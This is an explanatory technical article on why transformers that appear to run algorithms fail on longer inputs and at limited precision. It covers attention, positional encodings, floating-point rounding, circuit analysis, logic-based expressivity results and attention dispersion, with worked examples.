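# Why Transformers That Seem to Run an Algorithm Fail on Longer Inputs and at Limited Precision

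## How a transformer computes, and how longer inputs test it

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and makes a prediction from it, usually of the next symbol. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Researchers also train very small ones on tasks with a known right answer, such as sorting numbers, adding them or checking that brackets match. For these tasks, researchers can write down a correct procedure and then look for it inside the network.

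These models often reach perfect accuracy on inputs like those in their training data but make mistakes on longer ones. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a two-layer transformer to sort lists of 16 numbers, using many different random starting weights. All the resulting models sorted lists of 16 perfectly, but on longer lists some remained almost error-free while others broke down. Limited precision causes a related problem. Hardware stores each number in the network in a small number of bits, and a procedure that works with exact numbers may not work with rounded ones. Researchers disagree about why a model that seems to run an algorithm fails in these ways, and the dispute depends on details of what a transformer calculates.

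### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts the input into tokens. A token is typically a piece of a word in a language model, and a single letter, number or bracket in the small test tasks. The input layer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), every later layer takes a sequence of n vectors and returns a sequence of n vectors, so each position in the input has its own vector at every layer.

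A layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before: each reads the current vector, computes an update and adds it on. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as a sum:

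stream after layer L = input vectors + all attention updates up to layer L + all MLP updates up to layer L

The formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that fits this description only approximately. The sum makes a transformer easier to analyze because researchers can delete or swap a single term and see how the output changes.

The model computes its answer from the top layer's vector at the last position. For a yes-or-no task, it converts this vector into one probability and accepts the input if the probability is at least one half. A language model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token, appends the chosen token to the input and runs again.

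### Attention as a weighted average

An attention module contains several heads that run in parallel. At every position, each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get query, key and value vectors. The attention score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension. In models that generate text, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity.

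A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into attention weights:

weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head takes the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

Suppose a head has four keys with scores 3, 0, 0 and 0. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, the first token gets 20.1/23.1, or about 0.87, of the weight, and the other three get about 0.043 each. If the first token's value is 1 and the others' values are 0, the head returns 0.87, whereas a perfect lookup would return 1. The result gets closer to 1 as the score margin, the gap between the right token's score and its competitors', grows. With a margin of 6, the first token gets 0.993 of the weight. With a margin of zero, all four tokens get a quarter each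 and the head returns a plain mean, which is useful for measuring proportions. Softmax never gives a token with a finite score exactly zero weight, so each token added to the input reduces the weight on the others, and one of the views below depends on this.

### Positional encodings

Apart from the ban on later positions, this calculation does not depend on where a token stands. Swapping two earlier tokens does not change the average that a head in the first layer returns. Designers therefore supply a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's place. In the simplest version, the input layer adds a position vector to each token's vector. The original transformer of 2017 computed that vector from sines and cosines of the position number. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula and lists alternatives from theoretical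 work, including i/n, the position divided by the input length. Other models learn a separate vector for each position during training. Many current language models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score reflects the distance between the two tokens. Gatmiry and colleagues used no positional encoding in their sorting models, an option known as NoPE. The ban on later positions is then the only source of information about order.

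### Numbers with few bits

In theory these quantities are real numbers, but a chip stores them as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a string of significant bits. The exponent bits set the range of sizes a number can have, and the significant bits set how finely spaced the available numbers are within that range. *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* (Henry, Tang and Heinecke, 2019) explains that bfloat16 keeps the whole range of the older float32 format but cuts the significant bits from 24 to 8. *ZipCCL* (2026) calls bfloat16 the most commonly used format for training language models, citing Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral as examples.

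| Format | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Next number above 1 | Every whole number exact up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 24 | 1.00000012 | 16,777,216 |
| float16 | 5 | 11 | 1.00098 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | 1.0078 | 256 |

When a result falls between two available numbers, the hardware rounds it, normally to the nearer one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which becomes 1.0 in bfloat16. Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. One of the paper's examples adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum, 0.0043, is just over half the step from 1 to the next bfloat16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1.0 one at a time, the result rounds back to 1.0 each time. Rounding also stops a running count in bfloat16 at 256, because 257 needs nine significant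 bits and bfloat16 has only eight.

Real systems are more precise than that. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) profiled the routines that run language models on graphics chips and found that most of the arithmetic inside each routine uses float32. Errors arise when a routine rounds its result to bfloat16 before passing it on, and they grow from layer to layer. Answers begin to change only once the errors exceed the gap between the two most probable answers. The effect can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same competition problems under twelve hardware set-ups, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

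Theorists reduce all this to the assumption of fixed precision, which means that every number has a set number of bits, however long the input. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) treats this as the natural restriction because real devices work that way. Much other theory assumes log precision, in which the bits per number grow with the logarithm of the input length.

### An algorithm or a table of cases

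A model that sorts every list of 16 numbers correctly may still not have learned to sort. There are finitely many possible inputs at any fixed length, so a large enough table of inputs and answers would score just as well. Strobl and colleagues note that in theory, too, capping the length makes every task a finite set of strings, which erases many of the distinctions between easy and hard tasks. An algorithm is a fixed set of steps that gives the right answer at every length. A network implements one if its internal quantities correspond to the algorithm's intermediate values and change as the steps prescribe.

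A transformer may learn a rule that works for nearly all inputs of the training length because of something that is true only at that length. This is a more realistic worry than a memorized table of answers, which is seldom a serious possibility. Gatmiry and colleagues, for example, drew fresh random lists at each training step from a space so large that repeats were very unlikely, so their models could hardly have memorized the answers.

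Longer inputs can expose such a rule, and this test is easy to run on a transformer. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) observe in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that, apart from positional encodings, one fixed set of weights defines a function on sequences of any length. A transformer trained on short inputs can therefore be tested on longer ones without modification. Length generalization means correct output on inputs longer than any seen in training. Such inputs are out of distribution, meaning that they differ from what the training process supplied.

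Counting makes a simple example. The prompt contains two numbers, and the model must list every number from the first to the second and then stop. Zhou and colleagues spell out an algorithm:

1. Find the most recent start marker and read the two numbers after it, a and b.
2. Read the latest token. If it is the marker that ends the prompt, output a. If it equals b, stop.
3. Otherwise output the latest number plus one.

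No step in this procedure depends on the length of the list. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 counted almost perfectly at length 100, and the study reports some evidence that the trained models follow this procedure. In the experiments of *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), accuracy held at substantially longer lengths on some tasks but collapsed soon after the training length on others. The tasks where it held were those that can be written in C-RASP, a small programming language of counting and comparing.

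Success at twice the training length is weak evidence that a model will succeed at a hundred times that length. A wrong answer on a long input might mean that the model never learned the algorithm, or that it did but lost accuracy while running it. Zhou and colleagues do not expect even a model that has learned roughly the right program to be perfect at arbitrary lengths, because training is noisy and precision is finite.

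### Three test tasks

Much of the evidence comes from three yes-or-no tasks. In majority, the input is a string of a's and b's, and the answer is yes if it has more a's than b's. In parity, the answer is yes if the number of a's is odd. The string "abaab", with three a's and two b's, is a yes for both. In bounded-depth bracket matching, the answer is yes if every bracket closes in the right order and no more than D brackets are ever open at once. With D = 2, "([])" is a yes, "([)]" is a no because the brackets cross, and "((()))" is a no because it goes three deep. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) instead defines parity by an even number of 1s, which swaps yes and no, and counts a tie as a majority. It uses the standard name for the bracket task, Dyck-(k, D), where k is the number of bracket types.

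All three have small algorithms that work at every length. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) notes that a two-state machine is enough for parity. The machine changes state at each a and ignores each b. The bracket task requires a list of the open brackets, which is never longer than D. Majority requires a count that can grow without limit, but a single attention head can compute majority in exact arithmetic. The head gives each a the value +1 and each b the value −1 and weights all tokens equally, so the average is positive exactly when there are more a's than b's.

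Parity is simple for a two-state machine, but it may not be simple for a transformer. Changing any one letter of a string flips the parity answer, but it flips the majority answer only when the count is close. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) links majority's lower sensitivity to the finding that transformers learn it more easily than parity, even though the classical ranking of formal languages ranks majority as more complex.

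### Looking inside

Length tests look only at a model's inputs and outputs. A mechanistic explanation identifies which internal parts of the network produce the output, and by what steps. It usually takes the form of a circuit. If we draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is the part of the graph that does a particular job. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example, the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern. After A B C A B, the next token should be C. A head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C holds a record of B. At the final B, a head in a later layer attends mostly to the position with that record, so the model predicts C.

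Researchers test such an explanation by ablation, which means removing or neutralizing part of the model to see what depends on it. They can replace the part's output with zero, its average, or its output on another input (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026). When Gatmiry and colleagues ablated the second attention layer of their sorting models, some models kept full accuracy at the training length and others fell to about zero. Models with identical scores before ablation were therefore sorting in different ways, and only those that needed the second layer could sort longer lists.

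Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, or a reduced copy of the model built from it, reproduces what the full model does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) defines it for one prompt, where the expected next word is "eat", as the probability of "eat" with everything outside the circuit set to zero, divided by its probability in the full model. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit itself set to zero instead. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness; the study's circuit of 11 neurons scored 0.95 and 0.2. *MechRL* (2026) instead measures faithfulness by comparing the full distributions over next tokens. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of inputs on which an extracted program and the original model make the same predictions, and accepts 90%.

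These scores need careful interpretation even on familiar inputs. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behavior. Ablation can also push a network into states that never arise in normal use, though *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that this should harm performance much more often than help it. Replacing a part with its average output can remove variation that the model depends on. To reduce that risk, the study also runs the reverse test, confirming that ablating the supposedly relevant parts destroys performance. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found pairs of equally large circuits in which the one with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the intact model's behavior.

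Researchers compute faithfulness over a chosen set of inputs, and Huang and colleagues point out that circuits are usually tied to particular input lengths and templates. A circuit that accounts for everything a model does at length 16 may explain the same model poorly at length 64.

### Four views of the cause

One explanation for failure on longer inputs is that, for some tasks, a transformer with fixed precision cannot represent an algorithm that is correct at every length, whatever its training. A second is that the model may have the right algorithm, but attention and rounded arithmetic lose accuracy as the input grows, until the answer is wrong. A third is that a longer input puts tokens at positions that never occurred in training. A fourth is that training finds a solution that is correct only around the training lengths, even when the same network could have represented a general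 one.

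## View one: fixed precision rules the algorithm out

Training can only choose among the functions an architecture can compute. If none of them solves a task at every input length, no amount of data will help, and a model with a perfect score on short inputs must be using a method that fails on longer ones. Theorists have proved that transformers with few bits per number have this limitation, even on tasks as simple as checking that a string repeats "ab". The scope of the proofs depends on which of the model's numbers have few bits.

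### How many bits, and where

*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) lists polynomial precision alongside fixed and log precision. With polynomial precision, the number of bits can grow as a power of the input length n. The most generous assumption is exact arithmetic on fractions or real numbers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* adds a setting in which the number of bits grows with log n inside attention and is fixed everywhere else.

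Log precision matters for counting because a count that can reach n takes about log₂ n bits to store, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. A model with fixed precision therefore can't distinguish n tokens from n + 1 once n is large enough, while a model with log precision always can.

Each assumption corresponds to a class of languages, where a language is the set of strings for which the right answer is yes. Two of the classes come from circuit theory, which suits transformers because they, like the circuits in these classes, have a fixed number of layers and process all positions in parallel. AC0 contains the tasks that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. Each gate may read any number of inputs. AC0 contains neither parity nor majority. TC0 adds gates that output 1 when most of their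 inputs are 1. These gates make counting possible, so TC0 contains majority, parity, addition and multiplication.

Log-precision transformers can only perform tasks in TC0. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that every log-precision transformer has an equivalent formula in first-order logic with majority. Formulas in this logic make statements about positions that begin "for some position", "for every position" or "for most positions". With arithmetic on the position numbers, these formulas describe the tasks in TC0. The proof does not show that transformers can perform every task in TC0, and they may be unable to perform some of them.

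With fewer bits, transformers recognize much smaller classes of languages, and the theorems characterize those classes exactly. Transformers with fixed precision throughout and no positional encoding recognize exactly the languages definable in LTL[P], a logic that can express that something was true earlier in the input. If the number of bits used inside attention can grow with log n, where n is the input length, the class becomes the languages definable in C-RASP, a small programming language for counting and comparing.

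With exact real arithmetic, a softmax transformer can do more than count. Lin and Barcelo report that it can check whether the number of a's is at least the square of the number of b's. They also note that nobody knows the exact limits of what softmax transformers can compute.

Early work reached opposing results because it used different idealizations. Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* studied hard attention, in which a head reads only the token with the highest score. That paper and *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* placed such models inside the circuit class AC0, which cannot compute parity. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinković proved transformers Turing-complete, meaning that they can run any computer program, but their proof needs unbounded precision and a model that reads back its own intermediate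 output. Neither result covers a softmax model that has fixed precision and answers without intermediate output. Hard attention overstates what that model can do, because it can select the nearest of several tokens with equal scores, while softmax has to average them.

### Why a fixed-precision model cannot keep count

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) gives the exact result for softmax. The transformer it analyzes has fixed precision and no positional encoding. Each position attends only to earlier positions, never to itself, and the model gives its answer at an end marker after the last letter.

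A formula of LTL[P] is true or false at a given position in a string. The simplest formulas are true wherever a particular letter appears. "And", "or" and "not" combine formulas, and the operator P, read "previously", makes a formula that is true if the one inside it was true at some earlier position. For example, P(a) is true if an a occurred earlier. P(b and P(a)) is true if a b occurred earlier with an a somewhere before it, so at the end marker it is true for exactly the strings in which some a comes before some b.

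To show that every such transformer has an equivalent formula, the proof works through the network and describes each number in it:

1. Every number comes from a finite list of values. For each coordinate of the vectors and each value on the list, the proof constructs a formula that is true at just those positions where the coordinate has that value. In the input layer, this formula is a list of letters.
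2. The MLP and the other operations on single positions have finitely many possible inputs. Each amounts to a finite table of cases, which "and", "or" and "not" can express.
3. The denominator of softmax is a sum of non-negative numbers. Suppose that the only available values are 0, 1 and infinity. The sum is 0 if there are no 1s, 1 if there is exactly one, and infinity if there are two or more, or if any term is infinite. Working out the sum requires counting only up to two. A longer list of values raises this threshold but never removes it.
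4. The attention weights should add up to 1, and there is a smallest positive number. Only a limited number of weights can therefore differ from zero. The weighted average is a sum with a bounded number of terms, and counting up to a threshold is again enough to describe it.

The limit in step 4 is the maximum attention span:

N_max = min(1, largest finite number) / smallest positive number, rounded down

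LTL[P] can count up to any fixed threshold by nesting P. "At least two earlier a's" is P(a and P(a)), and "at least three" is P(a and P(a and P(a))). So the model can record that an a has occurred, or that five have, but it cannot hold a count that grows with the input.

The rounding would seem to threaten even the record that an a occurred. Suppose that the smallest positive number is 1/8 and that the hardware rounds down. A head that spreads its attention evenly over eight matching tokens gives each a weight of 1/8. With nine, each should get 1/9, which becomes zero, and the head returns 0, just as it does when there is no match at all. Earlier constructions avoided this by assuming more precision. Li and Cotterell avoid it with a second layer. Let X be the property to look for:

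1. A first head attends evenly to all earlier positions with property X. It returns 1 if there are between one and N_max of them. It returns 0 if there are none, and also, wrongly, if there are more than N_max.
2. The MLP marks each position that has property X and at which the first head returned 1. There are never more than N_max marks, because after that many matches the head returns 0.
3. In the next layer, a second head attends evenly to all earlier marked positions. Their number stays within the span, so this head works at any length. It returns 1 exactly when at least two earlier positions had property X.
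4. The MLP combines the two heads with "or". If there is exactly one earlier match, the first head is right. If there are more, the second is.

With a span of just one token, the construction gives these values on a string of five positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is true here | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
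| Second head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head: X was true earlier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head makes errors at positions 4 and 5, where there are two earlier matches, and the second head corrects them. Since "previously" works at every length, so does every formula of LTL[P], and the transformer and the logic are equally powerful. This equivalence also holds for models that predict the next token instead of outputting yes or no.

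### The automaton that never returns

An equivalent description of LTL[P] in terms of automata makes it easier to see what the logic cannot express. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. Li and Cotterell show that a language is in LTL[P] exactly when its smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. The automaton may still stay in one state for any number of letters.

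The automaton for "some a comes before some b" has this form. It waits for an a, then for a b, and then accepts whatever follows. An automaton of this kind with five states can change state at most four times, even on an input of a million letters.

LTL[P] includes "the first letter is b", because the answer never changes after that letter, but excludes "the last letter is b", because the answer can change with every letter. Without positional encodings, a transformer cannot check the most recent letter, because its attention cannot distinguish the nearest token from others like it.

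Most transformers in use are slightly weaker still, because their positions can also attend to themselves. Without positional encodings, such a model cannot check whether a string begins with "bb". A head averages over one b at the first position and over two identical b's at the second. Both averages are the same, so the two positions have identical vectors in every layer.

### Working through the languages

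The language (ab)* contains every string made of "ab" repeated zero or more times. If a is an opening bracket and b is a closing one, this is bracket matching at depth 1. The language's automaton moves to a second state on each a and returns to the first on each b, and this loop puts the language outside LTL[P].

A more direct argument compares two strings. Li and Cotterell prove that a formula with at most K nested uses of "previously" gives the same answer for K copies of "ab" as for K copies followed by one more a. For K = 2, the strings are "abab" and "ababa". From the end marker, a formula with two levels of nesting can establish which letters occurred and which letters came before each of them. In "abab", the first a follows nothing, the first b follows only an a, and the second a and second b each follow both letters. The extra a in "ababa" also follows both letters, so the formula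 cannot detect it. Yet "abab" belongs to the language and "ababa" does not. Every transformer of this kind is equivalent to a formula with some nesting depth K, so it must misclassify one of the two strings for that K.

Majority is outside LTL[P] for a simpler reason. A finite automaton can recognize every language in LTL[P], but it cannot track the difference between two symbol counts when that difference can grow without limit.

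C-RASP has the operations these tasks need. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* builds C-RASP formulas from letter tests, "and", "not" and comparisons of counts. The term #[φ] is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, where the formula φ is true. A comparison multiplies such counts by whole numbers, adds or subtracts them, and tests the result against a whole number with <, ≤, =, ≥ or >. A program is a list of formulas in which later lines can use earlier ones. It accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position.

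In C-RASP, "previously φ" is short for saying that #[φ] is at least 2, or that it is at least 1 and φ is false here. "Historically φ", meaning that φ has been true at every position so far, is short for #[not φ] = 0. C-RASP therefore contains everything in LTL[P]. It can also compare two growing counts with each other, whereas LTL[P] can compare a count only with a fixed threshold. This lets C-RASP express majority as #a − #b > 0.

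Brackets up to depth 4 take six lines, again with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one:

| Line | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| lower | #a − #b ≥ 0 | No more brackets have closed than opened. |
| upper | #a − #b ≤ 4 | At most four brackets are open. |
| bounded | lower and upper | Both conditions hold at this position. |
| all_bounded | historically bounded | Both have held at every position so far. |
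| balanced | #a = #b | No bracket is open now. |
| result | all_bounded and balanced | The string is correct. |

On the string "abba", the difference #a − #b after each letter is 1, 0, −1 and 0. The last value satisfies "balanced", but "lower" is false at the third letter, so the program rejects the string. Changing the 4 to a 1 gives a program for (ab)*. Counting is enough here because there is only one type of bracket. It would not detect the mismatched bracket types in a string such as "([)]", where the counts are correct.

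Attention with log n bits can do this arithmetic by averaging +1s and −1s, as it does for majority. The exact count doesn't have to leave the attention step, because later layers use only the true-or-false result of the comparison, which fits in a fixed number of bits.

Parity has no C-RASP program. This is plausible because parity is sensitive to every letter, and Lin and Barcelo cite a proof for an equivalent counting logic. They add that parity becomes expressible if formulas can also count later positions. The number of a's is odd exactly when one of them has as many a's before it as after it. Models that generate text cannot attend to later positions, so they cannot carry out this test.

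In exact arithmetic, a softmax transformer with suitable positional encodings can compute parity, though training may not find the necessary weights. Li and Cotterell point out that fixed precision cannot always represent the encodings this construction uses. At fixed precision, any positional encoding only adds statements about positions, such as "this position is even", to the logic that describes the model. First-order logic with every possible statement of that kind describes exactly AC0, which does not contain parity. So no positional encoding lets a model with fixed precision throughout compute parity at every length.

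The table shows which classes contain which languages. Where the class is only an upper limit, a transformer may fall short of it.

| Bits available | Class | (ab)* | Depth-4 brackets | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed throughout, no positional encoding | LTL[P] (exact) | no | no | no | no |
| Fixed throughout, any positional encoding | AC0 (upper limit) | yes | yes | no | no |
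| Fixed outside attention, log n inside | C-RASP (exact) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Log n throughout | TC0 (upper limit) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Local attention and rotary encodings

Few language models match the assumptions of the LTL[P] theorem exactly, and two papers from 2026 examine what common design choices add to LTL[P]. One such choice is to let some heads attend only to a short window of recent tokens, usually to save computation. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, prove that this also makes the model more powerful. Mixing ordinary heads with heads that attend only to the preceding token adds an operator Y, meaning "true at the previous position", which extends the class from LTL[P] to LTL[P,Y].

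This makes (ab)* recognizable. A nonempty string belongs to it if it starts with a, ends with b and never has the same letter twice in a row, and Y can check the last condition. Brackets nested to depth 2 are still not recognizable, because each letter in a long run of "ababab" has the same neighbors whether the run stands alone or sits inside an outer pair of brackets. The model would have to track which case applies, and the input can switch between the two any number of times.

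Local heads cannot replace ordinary ones. A model with only local heads can use only a fixed number of letters at the end of the string, so it cannot check the first letter. The most powerful window size is one token. A head that averages over the last four tokens can detect that one of them was an "a", but without positional encodings it cannot tell which one.

*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) separates two versions of rotary encodings. In the periodic version, each rotation repeats after a whole number of tokens, so the model can store one cycle in a table. The class is then LTL[P,MOD], in which formulas can also refer to the remainder when the position number is divided by some fixed number. This gives another way to define (ab)*, by requiring an even length, an a at every odd position and a b at every even position. Parity is still outside the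 class, because the remainders come from counting positions and parity depends on counting a's.

Conventional rotary encodings never repeat, because their fastest component turns by one radian per token and no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. They let a head look back a fixed distance by giving its highest score to the token exactly k places back. This works only up to some maximum input length, because the longer the input, the closer some other token comes to the same angle.

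For the component that turns one radian per token, a token n places from the target has a score margin proportional to 1 − cos(n). This expression is about 0.04 at six places, 0.00016 at 44 and 0.000000002 at 710. Once the margin is too small for the number format, the head can no longer isolate its target. Jerad and colleagues prove that the model can imitate all of LTL[P,Y] up to the length where this happens, and that for any chosen length some combination of angle, score scale and precision is sufficient. They have no characterization of conventional rotary models that holds at all lengths.

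### Theorems about all lengths, models at bounded ones

All of this concerns inputs of unlimited length, but in practice input length is always limited. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window. Within any such limit, every language is finite, so a large enough network can represent it. A theorem that a model must eventually fail is of little use if it fails only on inputs longer than anyone will supply.

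The objection is strongest against LTL[P]. The smallest positive number in float32 is so small that the weights in an even average do not round to zero until the input exceeds the maximum attention span, which is more than 10³⁷ tokens. The argument about (ab)* has the same weakness, since it guarantees an error only at K repetitions, where K is the nesting depth of the equivalent formula. The proof builds that formula by nesting "previously" once for each item to count, so K may be as large as the span. Such a theorem cannot explain why a model trained at length 16 fails at length 64.

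At realistic lengths, C-RASP is arguably the better description. Counting to 256,000 takes 18 bits, and float32 has 24 significant bits. Language models commonly do most of the arithmetic inside each routine in float32 and round to bfloat16 only between routines. This is close to the split setting, where precision grows inside attention and is fixed outside it. If so, a real model has enough precision to compute majority, (ab)* and depth-4 brackets at any length used in practice, and a failure on one of them needs another explanation.

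The defender of view one has a better reply for parity. C-RASP can handle parity up to a cap, but the obvious program just checks whether the number of a's is 1, or 3, or 5, and so on. A cap of 256,000 letters requires 128,000 comparisons, and a higher cap requires more. Such a program is a table of answers, which an algorithm is supposed to replace. A trained network has a fixed size, so however it gets parity right on short strings, it cannot be using a C-RASP procedure that works at all lengths. The theorem doesn't establish where the errors begin, but it implies that if an investigator finds what looks like a general parity algorithm inside such a model, that description is wrong somewhere.

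Small networks do not necessarily fail early, so a model's size and precision are not enough to predict the length at which it breaks. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) considers inputs that write out a count in binary, one number after another. It shows that transformers with hard attention can check that each number is one more than the last, for counts up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, although the size of the network grows only polynomially with N. For N = 6, the count already reaches about 18 quintillion.

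Trained models do fail early, however, and on the languages that the theory singles out. When Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, none was perfect on a language outside LTL[P], not even on (ab)*. This result supports the theory less than it seems to, because the models used float32 and the test strings were far shorter than the attention span, so the loss of attention weights that the proof relies on had not occurred. The logic classified the tasks correctly, but something other than limited precision must have caused the errors at those lengths.

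## View two: attention and rounding lose accuracy as inputs grow

A network may represent a correct procedure and still carry it out badly on a long input. The right token may receive too small a share of the attention weight, or rounding may make two different quantities equal. Attention weights become diluted even in exact arithmetic, so dilution could explain errors at lengths where the theorems about limited precision do not yet apply.

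### Why attention weights must spread

A head that looks up one token gives it a high score and the others low scores, but each additional token still takes a little weight. In the earlier example, with scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0, the first token got 0.87 of the weight. If the input grows to 100 tokens and the new ones also score 0, the first token gets 20.1/(20.1 + 99), or 0.17. At 1,000 tokens it gets 0.02.

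Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this happens to any head with bounded scores. Suppose that every score lies between m and M, however long the input, and let d be the spread, M − m. Then for every token k:

weight on token k = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)) ≤ exp(M) / (n · exp(m)) = exp(d)/n

The inequality holds because the numerator is at most exp(M) and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m). Swapping m and M in this argument shows that the weight is at least exp(−d)/n. Every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is what dispersion means. In the example, d is 3, so the upper bound at 100 tokens is 0.20, slightly above the true value of 0.17.

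A transformer with a finite vocabulary cannot avoid this loss of accuracy by producing ever larger attention scores on longer inputs. There are only finitely many input vectors, so they all lie in a bounded region. MLPs are continuous functions, so they map a closed, bounded region to another one. Attention returns a weighted average, which cannot lie outside the range of the vectors it averages. Queries and keys therefore stay within limits that do not depend on n, and so do the scores. The argument fails for heads that attend only to a fixed window. It also fails for ALiBi, a positional encoding that lowers each score by a penalty proportional to the token's distance, because these penalties have no upper limit.

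Dispersion harms the calculation of functions that Veličković and colleagues call sharp, meaning that their output depends on a fixed number of their inputs. Taking the maximum of a list, copying a token and retrieving a fact are all sharp. Dispersion doesn't harm the calculation of majority, which isn't sharp, because the head that computes it needs equal weights of 1/n.

### How sharp trained heads are

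The length at which dispersion matters depends on the spread. A head does best when one token has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest, which gives

best possible weight = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−d))

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in every head of Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two open language models from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The table shows the best possible weights calculated from some of their measurements, along with those for a hypothetical input of 256,000 tokens with the same spread.

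| Head | Spread | Best weight among 4,000 | Best weight among 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, lowest | 2.28 | 0.002 | 0.00004 |
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 2B, highest | 14.78 | 0.998 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 7B, highest | 32.74 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The sharpest heads could pick out one token from a very long input, while the average head could not pick out one even from 4,000. Real attention weights would be lower than these because some competing tokens score above the minimum. But an average head may not need to pick out a single token. Whether a particular algorithm keeps working as inputs grow depends on the few heads that do its lookups, so we can't determine it from an average over all heads.

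By the same formula, a head needs a score margin of ln(n − 1) + ln(w/(1 − w)) over the other tokens to keep a share w of its weight on one token. Each doubling of the input raises the required margin by about 0.69. A head that puts 0.99 of its weight on one token out of 16 has a margin of about 7.3. With the same margin, it would put only 0.08 on one token out of 16,384.

Training does little to widen that margin once softmax is sharp at the training length, because the gradient that would push the wrong scores lower almost disappears. A wider margin also requires larger weights in the query and key matrices, because layer normalization limits the size of the vectors they multiply. So a head can be nearly perfect on training inputs even though its margin is much too small for longer ones.

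### Finding the maximum of a longer list

Veličković and colleagues built a small network, with one attention head between two MLPs, to study dispersion. They trained it to report a feature of the largest item in a set, using sets of up to 16 items. They then tested it on sets of up to 16,384 items and averaged the results over ten runs. They also tested a remedy, adaptive temperature, without retraining the network.

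| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Accuracy fell gradually, as expected from dilution, and the attention weights became more equal. When Gemma 2B had to find the maximum of longer and longer lists, attention in its first layer also became more evenly spread.

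Adaptive temperature divides all of a head's scores by a number θ. A value below 1 widens the gaps between scores and so sharpens the weights. The method chooses θ from the entropy H of the weights, which is high when they are nearly equal:

1/θ = −1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴

At H = 2, for example, this roughly doubles every score. To get the formula, the researchers collected inputs on which the largest item had not received the highest score, and found the temperature that gave that item the most weight. They cap θ at 1, so the method cannot flatten attention.

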